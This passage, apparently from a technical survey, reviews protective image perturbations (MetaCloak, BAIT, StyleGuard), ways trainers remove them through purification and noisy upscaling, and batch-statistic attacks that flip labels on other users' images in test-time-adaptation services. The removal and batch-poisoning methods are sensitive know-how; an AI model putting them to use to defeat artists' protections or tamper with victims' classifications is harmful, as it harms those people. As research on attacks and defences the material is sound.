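*MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues) identifies two weaknesses in Anti-DreamBooth. Anti-DreamBooth trains its surrogate partly on clean photographs, which the real trainer is assumed not to have, and simple changes to the protected images, such as blurring, remove much of the protection.

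MetaCloak borrows the staggered surrogates from MetaPoison. Its pool contains five diffusion models that start from the same pretrained version of Stable Diffusion and train on the person's photographs for different numbers of steps. For each update, the program picks one surrogate, trains a copy for one step on the perturbed photographs, and measures the denoising error after a randomly chosen transformation, such as a blur or crop. It seeks

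$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,g}\Big[L_{\text{denoise}}\big(\theta';\,g(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta'$ is the surrogate after its trial step and $g$ is the transformation. This adds expectation over transformation to the sampling of training stages. The default budget is 11/255, and protecting one person's photographs takes about three hours on a GPU.

In MetaPoison's unrolling, the altered images affect the goal only through the weights, whereas MetaCloak measures the error on the perturbed photographs themselves. MetaCloak also uses a first-order approximation that ignores how those photographs changed the weights during the trial step. The same approximation would leave MetaPoison with no gradient. MetaCloak therefore searches for photographs that are still hard to denoise after a model has just trained on them. Liu and colleagues expect a model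 trained on such photographs to learn the meaningless patterns in them, but the optimisation does not directly measure the quality of the pictures the model later generates.

In the main test, the trainer blurred, flipped, cropped and resized the photographs before training. The table shows a face detector's average confidence that the generated pictures contain a face, so lower numbers mean stronger protection.

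| Protection | VGGFace2 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 0.810 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, simpler version | 0.911 | 0.769 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, main version | 0.879 | 0.755 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, several generators | 0.801 | 0.841 |
| MetaCloak | 0.432 | 0.305 |

Anti-DreamBooth gave almost no protection in this test, while MetaCloak reduced the score by about half or more. On VGGFace2, MetaCloak's scores had a standard deviation of 0.489, close to the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average. Most pictures must therefore have scored near 0 or near 1, so roughly four in ten still contained a clear face.

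Most of the improvement came from the sampled transformations. On VGGFace2, adding only the transformations to the baseline lowered the score from 0.879 to 0.515, while adding only the meta-learning lowered it to 0.787. Adding both lowered it to 0.432. When the trainer did not transform the photographs, MetaCloak scored 0.296 and the main version of Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.341, but by one measure of facial similarity, the pictures generated after Anti-DreamBooth looked less like the person than those generated after MetaCloak.

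The protection also weakens when the trainer has clean photographs. In another test without transformations, MetaCloak reduced the face score from 0.958 to 0.068 when all four training photographs were perturbed, but only to 0.794 when one of the four was clean. Anti-DreamBooth weakened less sharply. With one clean photograph, the share of pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 50%. Someone who has already published unprotected photographs may therefore gain little from protecting new ones.

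For a black-box test, Liu and colleagues uploaded clean and perturbed photographs from VGGFace2 to Replicate, a commercial service that trains DreamBooth models for its customers. They knew the general training method but had limited knowledge of how the service prepares the photographs. They compared average face-detection scores and set no threshold for success. When the service trained the full model, the score fell from 98.9% with clean photographs to 21.8% with perturbed ones. The effect was weaker with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights reduces overfitting. They do not report how many people's photographs they uploaded, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

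### Protection across different vision tasks

MetaCloak is designed to protect photographs against one known use, training a model to generate pictures of a person. But someone could also use an online photograph to train a model that outlines objects, recognises places or fills in missing parts of a picture. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) train a generator to produce perturbations that spoil training for many such tasks, including tasks not used to train the generator.

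Their objective, the opposite of MetaCloak's, is to make the surrogate's training loss small. A model that can get the right answer from the perturbation tends to learn little from the rest of the picture. It then does badly on clean pictures, which lack the perturbation.

The generator's training uses several vision tasks, each with its own surrogate. The program regularly divides these tasks at random into two equal groups, one for support and one for query. It makes a trial update to the generator's weights $\phi$ on a support task, then tests the updated generator on a query task with a different objective. The lasting update is

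$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\beta\Big(\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\phi)+\nabla_\phi L_{\text{query}}\big(\phi-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\phi)\big)+g_{\text{flat}}\Big).$$

The last term, $g_{\text{flat}}$, favours flat regions of the loss. To compute it, the program takes a step that raises the support loss and measures the increase. It also reuses earlier measurements from the other tasks.

In the first experiment, the generator trained on six versions of one task, which was to outline an object marked by points, boxes or rough masks. Qu and colleagues tested it on related tasks with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. An object detector trained on clean images scored 48.7. Training on images with the generator's perturbations lowered the score to 3.9, but an earlier generator called UnSeg had already lowered it to 6.1, so there was little room for improvement.

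The difference was much larger on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, where most tasks were less like those used to train the generator. The table also includes a second generator that Qu and colleagues trained on a mix of semantic segmentation, object detection and human pose estimation.

| Task of the model trained on the images | Clean images | UnSeg | Qu and colleagues, outlining tasks | Qu and colleagues, mixed tasks |
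|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (score) | 41.1 | 36.6 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Scene recognition (accuracy) | 71.0% | 68.9% | 45.2% | 33.0% |
| Keypoint detection (error) | 3.1 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 22.5 |
| Filling in missing areas (error) | 59.3 | 61.5 | 80.4 | 133.2 |

Protection should lower the scores in the first two rows and raise the errors in the last two. Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a category, was one of the mixed training tasks, so the 7.5 in the last column is not a result on an unseen task. UnSeg trained on the same mix reached 9.2 on segmentation but left scene recognition at 61.9%. The protection is still partial, since a model that recognises a third of scenes correctly has learned something useful.

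Qu and colleagues also tested whether the held-out step is better than plain averaging. They replaced it with the query task's gradient at the generator's current weights, which amounts to adding the two tasks' gradients. With the generator trained on outlining tasks, this raised the segmentation score from 21.5 to 31.6 and scene accuracy from 45.2% to 56.1%. Removing the query task gave 32.5 and 57.0%, so almost all of its benefit came from testing the generator after the trial update. Extra computation is an unlikely explanation, because the full method took 32.1 hours to train and UnSeg took 29.2 hours on the same number of GPUs. This is stronger evidence for held-out testing than LLTA's results, which lacked such a comparison.

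### Starting from pretrained weights

Most earlier work on protecting images from classifiers assumes that the trainer starts from random weights, but in practice people often start from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested how well existing protections work in that case. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on protected ones. Random guessing would give 10%.

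| Protection | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues) | 10.2% | 14.4% |

One of the protections had almost no effect on the pretrained network, which reached 84.1% on unprotected images. A pretrained network can already recognise useful features, so it depends less on the shortcut that the perturbation creates. When Li and colleagues replaced the network's layers one by one with random ones, the protection gradually returned.

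Trainers sometimes freeze part of a pretrained network, leaving its weights unchanged. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that freezing the early layers weakens the perturbations most. Against one protection, accuracy reached 79.3% with the first two blocks of layers frozen, but only 12.4% with the last two frozen. According to Wang and colleagues, the early layers respond mainly to the smooth, large-scale structure of natural images, while the perturbations consist mostly of finer detail. Frozen early layers therefore filter out much of the perturbation before it reaches the layers that are still learning.

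A pretrained surrogate is one remedy, but it works well only if the trainer uses the same weights. Wang and colleagues made perturbations for one set of ImageNet weights. Accuracy was held to 28% when training started from those weights, but reached 45% or more with other pretrained weights. MetaPoison also benefited when the attacker knew the pretrained network, and altering about 25 of the 50,000 training images was then enough for every attack to succeed.

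BAIT, the method of Li and colleagues, changes the objective as well as the surrogate. A copy of the pretrained surrogate first takes a training step on perturbed images with their correct labels. BAIT then adds the perturbation for one category to an image from another, such as the "ship" perturbation to a picture of a cat, and adjusts the perturbation until the surrogate classifies the image as a ship. The perturbation therefore has to override what the network already recognises. Error-minimising noise generated with a pretrained surrogate left accuracy at 59.8%, compared with 14.4% for BAIT, so most of BAIT's advantage must come from other parts of the method.

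BAIT's perturbations also worked when the trainer's network had been pretrained on different data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.6% with weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 9.8% with weights pretrained on pictures of house numbers. The protection was less complete on CIFAR-100, where a network with ImageNet weights reached 20.8%, compared with 55.7% when trained on clean images and 1% from guessing.

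Wang and colleagues instead make the perturbation resemble natural image structure in the early layers, so that more of it passes through those layers. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, their method held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 46.9% for the best alternative they tested. These results don't show that BAIT is better, because Li and colleagues let every layer learn. Both groups tested game unlearnable examples, which held accuracy to 23.2% in Li and colleagues' experiments and 55.3% in Wang and colleagues'.

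These experiments perturb the whole training set, and BAIT uses one pattern for each category. People who post their own photographs rarely control every picture in a category, so the results probably overstate the protection an individual could expect.

### What each method held out

The table lists what differed between making each perturbation and testing it. The second column refers to the starting weights, since every test involved a new training run and so produced new final weights.

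| Method | Starting weights | Architecture | Training recipe | Task | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | New random weights | Yes | Learning rate, batch size, cropping | No | Google AutoML Vision, 20 models |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Other Stable Diffusion versions | Same family only | Rare word, caption, LoRA | No | Astria, two people, examples only |
| MetaCloak | Other Stable Diffusion versions, examples only | Same family only | LoRA | No | Replicate, number of people not reported |
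| Qu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately | Yes | No |
| BAIT | Other pretraining data | Yes | Image augmentation | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Other pretraining data | Yes | Frozen layers, different pretraining method | No | No |

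## Removing protective perturbations after release

Most tests of protective perturbations assume that the trainer uses the pictures more or less as published. A trainer can instead process them first to remove the perturbation. MetaCloak samples blurs and crops during optimisation to counter this, but a trainer has many other methods.

### The order of moves

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, argue that owners are at a disadvantage because they have to act first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, make the same argument:

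1. Once someone has downloaded a protected picture, its owner cannot change the perturbation in that copy.
2. Whoever trains on the picture chooses the processing later, and can try several methods.
3. The perturbation therefore has to work against processing that its maker must anticipate.

Let $V(\delta, g)$ be the protection that remains when the owner publishes perturbation $\delta$ and the trainer applies processing $g$. Whatever the two sides can choose from,

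$$\max_\delta \min_g V(\delta, g)\ \le\ \min_g \max_\delta V(\delta, g).$$

The owner chooses first on the left, and the trainer chooses first on the right. Suppose one perturbation keeps 90% of its effect after blurring and 10% after purification, which reconstructs the picture with a generative model. A second keeps 10% after blurring and 90% after purification, and a third keeps 50% after either. An owner who knew the trainer's choice could always keep 90%, but one who chooses first can be sure of only 50%.

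Methods like MetaCloak sample the processing in advance but maximise an average, so they do not necessarily produce the third perturbation. If nine in ten sampled transformations are blurs, the first perturbation has the best average, 82%, but a trainer who chooses purification removes nine-tenths of its effect. The trainer is also limited, because the processing must leave the face or artistic style intact.

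Artists largely cannot update the protection on pictures they have already published. They can replace a picture on their own site, but an internet archive may keep the old copy. They can use a better tool for new work, but forgers can still use their older pictures. After Hönig and colleagues finished their main study, the makers of Glaze and Mist, two of the tools they had tested, released new versions. Both failed against the same countermeasures in a smaller check on one artist's work. Glaze's makers then released version 2.1 to resist those countermeasures, but it did nothing for pictures already published.

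### Tests on protections for artists

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each artist and generated pictures from ten prompts. For each prompt, five paid annotators compared the result with a picture from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. If protection had no effect, annotators would prefer each picture about half the time.

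The table shows how often they preferred the picture made from protected art, first for quality and then for style.

| Protection | No countermeasure | Random noise | Purification | Noise, then upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 20.6% / 31.2% | 26.6% / 31.0% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 32.0% / 37.6% | 39.4% / 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% |

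Upscaling with added noise, which uses a generative model to enlarge a picture and fill in detail, removed most of the measured protection from all three tools. When the researchers took the best of four countermeasures for each picture, the rates rose to between 51% and 62%. That comparison favours the forger, because it sets the best of four attempts on protected art against one attempt on unprotected art, but a real forger can also make several attempts.

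The averages hide large differences between artists. Against Mist, upscaling won 12% of the quality comparisons for one artist and 66% for another. Owners cannot check in advance how well a tool will protect their work. The annotators were not artists, because most artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part.

Of the three protections, only Anti-DreamBooth optimises over sampled tasks, each a short stretch of simulated training. Glaze and Mist change a picture so that a fixed encoder gives it the features of a different image. As Hönig and colleagues describe them, none of the three samples the processing that a trainer might apply. The study therefore shows that the protections fail against processing they were not optimised for, but it does not test whether sampling that processing would help.

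The most successful countermeasures also used tools that existed before the protections were released. The protections' makers could have included these tools in their optimisation, so the forgers in the study did not need the advantage of moving second. The results are strong evidence against these three protections, but weaker evidence that no future protection could work.

### Trainers who take no countermeasures

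One reply is that many people who copy pictures will not bother to remove a perturbation. The table's first column partly supports this, since all three protections clearly reduced quality and style when the trainer used the pictures without removing the perturbations.

Protections can weaken even when nobody tries to remove them. Glaze's original evaluation implies a rate of at most 10% on the scale used here, but Hönig and colleagues measured 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style. They attribute the difference to small changes in the training set-up, such as the software library and settings, that were not meant to defeat Glaze. Social networks also compress uploaded pictures automatically, which may weaken the perturbation before a trainer receives them.

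Another reply is that a protection can be useful even if it only makes copying harder. Zhang and colleagues recommend judging protections by the extra data, computing time or queries that a trainer needs to get a usable model. This is a reasonable standard, but Hönig and colleagues' best countermeasure needs only ready-made tools and no access to the model's weights, so the added difficulty is probably small. Protection also visibly degrades artists' pictures and may encourage them to publish work they would otherwise have kept private.

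### Sampling the purifiers

A protection's maker can include purification in the optimisation. *StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of substitute purifiers and upscalers. Calculating a gradient through every step of a purifier takes too much memory, so the method adds a little noise to the protected picture and raises the purifier's error at one randomly chosen step. It also samples which image generator to attack and which simple transformations to apply.

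Li and colleagues report that sampling blurs and crops did not make MetaCloak robust to purification or noisy upscaling, but that StyleGuard withstood both, including purifiers not used in its optimisation. This is plausible given a related result from image classification. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that attacks optimised through one purifier succeeded through others 80.4% of the time on average. The third step of the order-of-moves argument therefore needs qualifying, because the maker may only have to sample processing that resembles what the trainer will use.

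Zhang and colleagues' survey lists 15 protections against training image generators and rates only two, StyleGuard and AntiPure, as resistant to purification. It rates MetaCloak and one other as resistant to simpler transformations, and the remaining 11, including Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth, as non-adaptive.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested four protections against DreamBooth by applying conventional filters and generative purifiers to the protected images. None kept its protective effect. The researchers gave each protection's maker full knowledge of the image generator and the training caption, reasoning that a perturbation that fails under these favourable conditions will also fail when its maker knows less.

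### JPEG compression

JPEG compression is harder to sample than a blur because it blocks the gradient. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It then divides the strength $F$ of each pattern by a fixed number $Q$ and rounds the result. Decoding multiplies by $Q$ again:

$$\hat F = Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(F/Q).$$

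Suppose a perturbation raises $F$ from 0 to 7. If $Q$ is 10, $F/Q$ is 0.7, which rounds to 1 and decodes to 10, so the change survives. If $Q$ is 40, $F/Q$ is 0.175, which rounds to 0, and the change disappears. JPEG uses larger values of $Q$ for fine detail, where perturbations often have much of their strength. A small change in $F$ usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the gradient the optimiser receives is zero almost everywhere.

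*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-through approximation. It rounds normally when it compresses the picture, but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 when it calculates the gradient. The factors $Q$ and $1/Q$ then cancel, and decoding reverses the other steps, so the method in effect applies the gradient measured on the compressed picture to the original.

This gradient does not directly identify the patterns that compression will remove. But a change too small to survive rounding does not alter the compressed picture, so the program tends to keep increasing it in the same direction until it survives or reaches the budget.

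The listed probabilities imply that 85% of the sampled transformations include compression, although the text gives the figure as about 70%. The program begins with light compression and gradually adds heavier compression during the first half of the run. It uses a budget of 8/255 and one surrogate, whereas MetaCloak uses five surrogates. It also simulates a step of the trainer's DreamBooth run, but the published algorithm restores the surrogate's old weights before updating the perturbation, which would make the simulated step useless. The text places the restoration after the perturbation update, so the published algorithm may contain a mistake.

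Fardin and colleagues compared their method with PhotoGuard, which attacks a fixed encoder and does not sample tasks. They measured Stable Diffusion's denoising error, where a higher number should mean stronger protection. The table shows five of the nine quality settings they tested; lower settings compress more.

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
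| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the highest error at all nine settings, but PhotoGuard was a weak competitor, with a lower error than unprotected pictures at five of them. Compression still removed much of the benefit, as MetaCloak-JPEG's lead over unprotected pictures was 0.36 at quality 100 but averaged 0.12 at the other settings. Fardin and colleagues report that 91.3% of the perturbation survives compression, but their measure compares the perturbation's size and direction before and after compression, not its effect on a model.

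Fardin and colleagues tested only four faces and did not train DreamBooth on the protected pictures, so it is unknown whether the higher error would spoil the generated images. The benefit of putting JPEG inside the loop is also untested, because they did not compare their method with MetaCloak or with a version that lacks the straight-through approximation.

It is also unclear how serious the gap was for MetaCloak. In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, super-resolution, a form of upscaling, was the only method that effectively removed MetaCloak's protection; JPEG compression did not. But *GAP-Diff* describes JPEG compression as an easy way to erase existing protections. MetaCloak-JPEG's developers believed it was the first method to pass gradients through simulated JPEG processing, but GAP-Diff had already done so in 2025.

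### Protection in the released model

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, propose that companies releasing image generators build protection into the models. Artists would still add a perturbation to a picture before publishing it, but the perturbation would work as a trigger. The company trains the model's encoder and part of its decoder to turn pictures with the trigger into a high-contrast pattern and to process other pictures normally.

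Anyone who downloads the model's weights can try to train this behaviour away. Kang and colleagues therefore use first-order meta-learning to prepare the model for such attempts. Starting from weights $\theta$, their program simulates a removal attempt that produces weights $\psi$, then minimises

$$L_{\text{before}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{after}}(\psi).$$

Both losses reward protection and normal behaviour on other pictures. Like first-order MAML, the program does not calculate a gradient through the simulated training.

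The short version simulates three to five training steps. Once per epoch, the long version also simulates a removal attempt over the whole training set and records the change in the weights, $\Delta$. It adds $\Delta$ to the current weights before simulating the three to five steps. This lets the program account for a later stage of removal without calculating a gradient through the whole attempt.

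Kang and colleagues then tried to remove the protection by training the encoder for 20 passes through 73 paintings. They measured protection by how different the model's edits of a protected picture looked from its edits of the clean original. The perturbation alone scored 0.225 on the unmodified model.

| Model | Protection before removal | After 20 passes | Fidelity on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
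| Built-in protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulations | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulations | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

With short simulations, the protection was gone after one pass, but with long ones the score was still 0.724 after ten passes. In a second run with the same settings, the score fell further, to 0.495 after 20 passes and 0.424 after 50, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

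Five simulated steps moved the weights 4% as far as ten passes of the real attempt did, while the long simulation moved them 59% as far. The two simulations matched the direction of the real attempt about equally well at that point, which suggests distance mattered more than direction. Two simulated steps were enough for MetaPoison, whose perturbations act throughout training, but protection stored in the weights has to survive as those weights change.

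Kang and colleagues combined a longer simulation with a penalty that applied when the model's reconstruction of a protected picture came too close to the original. With the longer simulation alone, the score after 20 passes was 0.161, compared with 0.622 when the penalty was included. The long version also reconstructed clean pictures less accurately, with a 5.2 dB loss in fidelity that corresponds to about 3.3 times the squared error.

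The removal attempt changed only the encoder, and Kang and colleagues did not adapt it to their defence. They tested one base model and one perturbation tool, Mist, at a budget of 2/255. They did not test whether purifying the image would remove the trigger. They describe the result as a delay for someone with a single consumer GPU rather than security.

This approach needs the model's developer to cooperate, whereas artists can use Glaze or Anti-DreamBooth without anyone's permission. It also assumes that forgers cannot get an unprotected copy of the weights, but they already can for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model in the experiment. A forger could also switch to another company's model, so most developers of capable open models would have to take part.

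A developer could help artists who have already published their work by making new models recognise the perturbations of existing tools, as Kang and colleagues recommend. This could protect old pictures without changing them. The developer would then face the artist's original problem, because nobody can recall model weights once others have downloaded them.

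## Sampling batches: attacks on models that adapt while in use

An operator can also change a released model's weights deliberately. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, so that it keeps working when they differ from its training data. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs might adapt to fog. Researchers usually measure the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, versions of standard image collections with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptation raised accuracy on the three by more than 5, 10 and 12 percentage points respectively, but also that it lets one user's images change the labels given to another user's images.

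Models that adapt while in use process images in batches, so an attacker can perturb their own images to change the label the model gives someone else's image in the same batch. Attackers normally can't see the rest of the batch, but they can treat each randomly composed batch as a task and look for perturbations that work across many batches.

### How one input affects another

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Suppose that image $i$, in a batch of $m$ images, produces the number $h_i$ at one such layer. The layer computes

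$$\mu=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m h_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m (h_k-\mu)^2,\qquad z_i=\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

It then multiplies $z_i$ by one learned weight, adds another, and outputs the result. Real layers also average over positions within each image and add a tiny constant to $\sigma^2$ to avoid dividing by zero.

An ordinary deployed network uses a fixed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its training data. Most test-time adaptation methods recompute them from the current batch, which helps correct for changes that affect all images, such as fog. Many also update some of the weights. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts the learned weights in the normalisation layers to make the model's predictions more confident.

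Suppose five images produce the numbers 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and the last image belongs to the victim. The mean is 2 and $\sigma$ is 1.26, so the victim's number normalises to 1.58. If an attacker replaces one of the images that produced a 2 with one that produces 12, the mean rises to 4, $\sigma$ rises to 4.20, and the victim's number normalises to 0. The victim's image has not changed, but the later layers receive 0 instead of 1.58.

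For small changes, another user's number $h_j$ affects the victim's at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_j}=-\frac{1}{m\sigma}\,(1+z_i z_j).$$

Wu and colleagues' published derivation has a minus sign inside the bracket, which seems to be a slip. In a batch of 200, the factor $1/m$ makes each image's influence small. But an attacker with several images can make their effects point in the same direction, and the combined effect can build up from layer to layer. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data, the rate is zero.

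### An attacker who can see the batch

Wu and colleagues' attack adjusts a few malicious images until the model assigns a chosen wrong label to one target image in the same batch. They tested it on 375 batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, choosing the target image and the wrong label at random each time. With 10 malicious images, or 5% of the batch, the attack succeeded 92.8% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, the same share of malicious images succeeded only 23% to 26% of the time, and the attack needed 40 of them to raise its success rate above 80%.

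This attacker knows the model's current weights and can read every other image in the batch. The main test also set no perturbation budget, so a malicious image could be any valid picture. Without a budget, 16 malicious images were enough for nearly complete success on ImageNet-C, but the attack needed 32 with a budget of 8/255.

Most of the effect came through the batch statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Wu and colleagues usually ignored the weight update when they computed the malicious images. Including it generally changed the success rate by less than one percentage point and took about ten times as long. But a larger weight update weakened the attack. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, success against Tent fell from 75.7% to 52.0% when Tent's learning rate was five times higher.

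In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests may exaggerate the risk. A company that adapts a model on its own servers does not normally reveal the changing weights, and its customers cannot read one another's uploads. In the paper's tests, where the attacker had the initial weights, some images and the service's answers to those images, adaptation methods were more robust than earlier studies had suggested.

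Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, measured how much an attacker gains from having the model's current weights. Wu and colleagues' attack on Tent succeeded 72.4% of the time with the current weights and 53.7% with only the initial ones.

The attacker also does not have the other users' images. Wu and colleagues suggested replacing them with pictures from the internet and minimising the expected loss, as in expectation over transformation. Nguyen and Nguyen did something similar with images the attacker already has.

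### Sampling the rest of the batch

In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the victim's image carries a trigger, a visual mark the attacker chose. The attacker wants the model to assign a particular wrong label $y^*$ to every image with the trigger. They send their own perturbed images to the service, and the attack requires the service to process these in the same batch as the victim's image.

The attacker prepares the perturbations on a local copy of the model. In each iteration, the program randomly divides the attacker's own images into three groups, whose proportions are also random. The victim group $V$ (5% to 20% of the images) receives the trigger and represents the images under attack. The support group $S$ (40% to 60%) receives the current perturbations. The benign group $B$ (the rest) stays unchanged and represents everyone else's images.

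The program passes all three groups through the model as one batch and adjusts the perturbations to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{V,S,B}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta_0}([V,\;S+\delta_S,\;B])\big|_V,\;y^*\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model's initial weights and $|_V$ means that only the victim group's predictions count. The support images affect this loss only through the batch statistics they share with the victim group. Each of the attacker's images has its own perturbation, and this one set of perturbations has to work across all the random divisions.

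The procedure is plain averaging with no inner adaptation step, so its "support group" is unrelated to the support step in MAML. Nguyen and Nguyen describe the procedure as simulating adaptation, but the program recomputes only the batch statistics and keeps the weights at $\theta_0$. The attacker therefore does not need to know how the service updates its weights.

A second objective keeps the model's predictions on other images close to normal, which makes the attack harder to notice.

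### How often the attack succeeded

Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack against five adaptation methods, with batches of 200 images and a budget of 16/255. The attacker controlled half of each batch. They compared it with two earlier attacks, FCA and one by Su and colleagues, both in their original form and with their loss functions moved into the sampled-batch procedure. The table shows the range of success rates across the five adaptation methods for one type of trigger.

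| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, original | 7.5–8.3% | under 0.2% | 0% |
| Su and colleagues, with sampled batches | 22.8–37.7% | 30.2–41.9% | 37.1–54.1% |
| FCA, original | 6.5–7.3% | under 0.2% | 0% |
| FCA, with sampled batches | 52.0–63.3% | 43.7–54.5% | 86.7–96.0% |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | 89.6–95.9% | 66.9–81.5% | 95.2–97.0% |

Without an attack, the model gave the chosen label to about 3% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10-C and to almost none on the other two datasets. With a second type of trigger, Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded 79% to 93% of the time.

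The older attacks improved sharply when they used sampled batches. Against Tent on CIFAR-10-C, for example, FCA's success rate rose from 6.67% to 54.80%. But the original FCA was not designed for this goal and did not use the trigger during optimisation. The sampled-batch version added information about the trigger as well as random sampling. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test a version that used the trigger but always divided the images in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the random sampling.

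The loss function also matters, but how much depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-C, FCA with sampled batches came close to Nguyen and Nguyen's own attack, while on CIFAR-10-C it was more than 30 points behind.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know the model's architecture and initial weights. This is plausible if the service started from a public model, but not if the company trained its own and kept it private. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) considers an attacker who knows neither and can only submit images. That attacker tries only to make the model perform worse in general.

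Controlling half of the batch is more demanding, because the attacker would have to send as many images as all the other users combined, at the right time to share a batch with the victim. Nguyen and Nguyen also let the attacker's share vary randomly between 10% and 50%. Average success fell to about 60% when all shares in that range were equally likely, and to about 38% when most were near the lower end. The older attacks averaged 14% or less under the same conditions.

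This drop has two possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. Fewer malicious images have less influence on the batch statistics. The perturbations were also optimised for batches in which 40% to 60% of the images carried them, so a share of 10% or 20% lies well outside the task distribution.

The attack's success also depends on the network. With the trigger used in the table, the attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 90% to 96% of the time on ResNet-32 but 41% to 76% on ResNet-50. The attacker had the initial weights of whichever network was under attack, so this comparison does not test transfer between architectures, although Nguyen and Nguyen say the results suggest that the attack transfers better to the smaller network. They also did not test the attack on a live service.

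### Replacing the mean with the median

Park and colleagues' defence, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount. The median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

In the five-image example, the median stays at 2 when the attacker's 12 appears. The victim's rescaled number still falls from 1.58 to 0.43, though not to 0. It falls because MedBN measures spread by the average squared distance from the median, which one extreme value can inflate. Park and colleagues also tried using the median to measure spread, which gave strong protection but made the model much less accurate.

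MedBN nevertheless blocked most of Wu and colleagues' attacks. The next table shows attack success on CIFAR-10-C by the number of malicious images in a batch of 200.

| Malicious images | Ordinary batch normalisation | MedBN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

On ImageNet-C, MedBN cut the success rate of an attack that used 20 malicious images from 97.8% to 0.4%. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C and from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

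MedBN was much less effective against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, which still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Park and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because it requires the attacker to control less than half of the batch, and here the attacker controlled exactly half. Park and colleagues' malicious images also had no meaningful perturbation budget, so they could produce extreme values, which a median largely ignores. Nguyen and Nguyen's perturbations were small but affected 100 images, and many small shifts in the same direction can move a median. Nguyen and Nguyen did not report how well MedBN works against their attack when the attacker controls a smaller share of the batch.

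### Averaging and filtering

A model can also limit the influence of any one batch by averaging its statistics over time:

$$\hat\mu_t=\alpha\hat\mu_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\mu_t.$$

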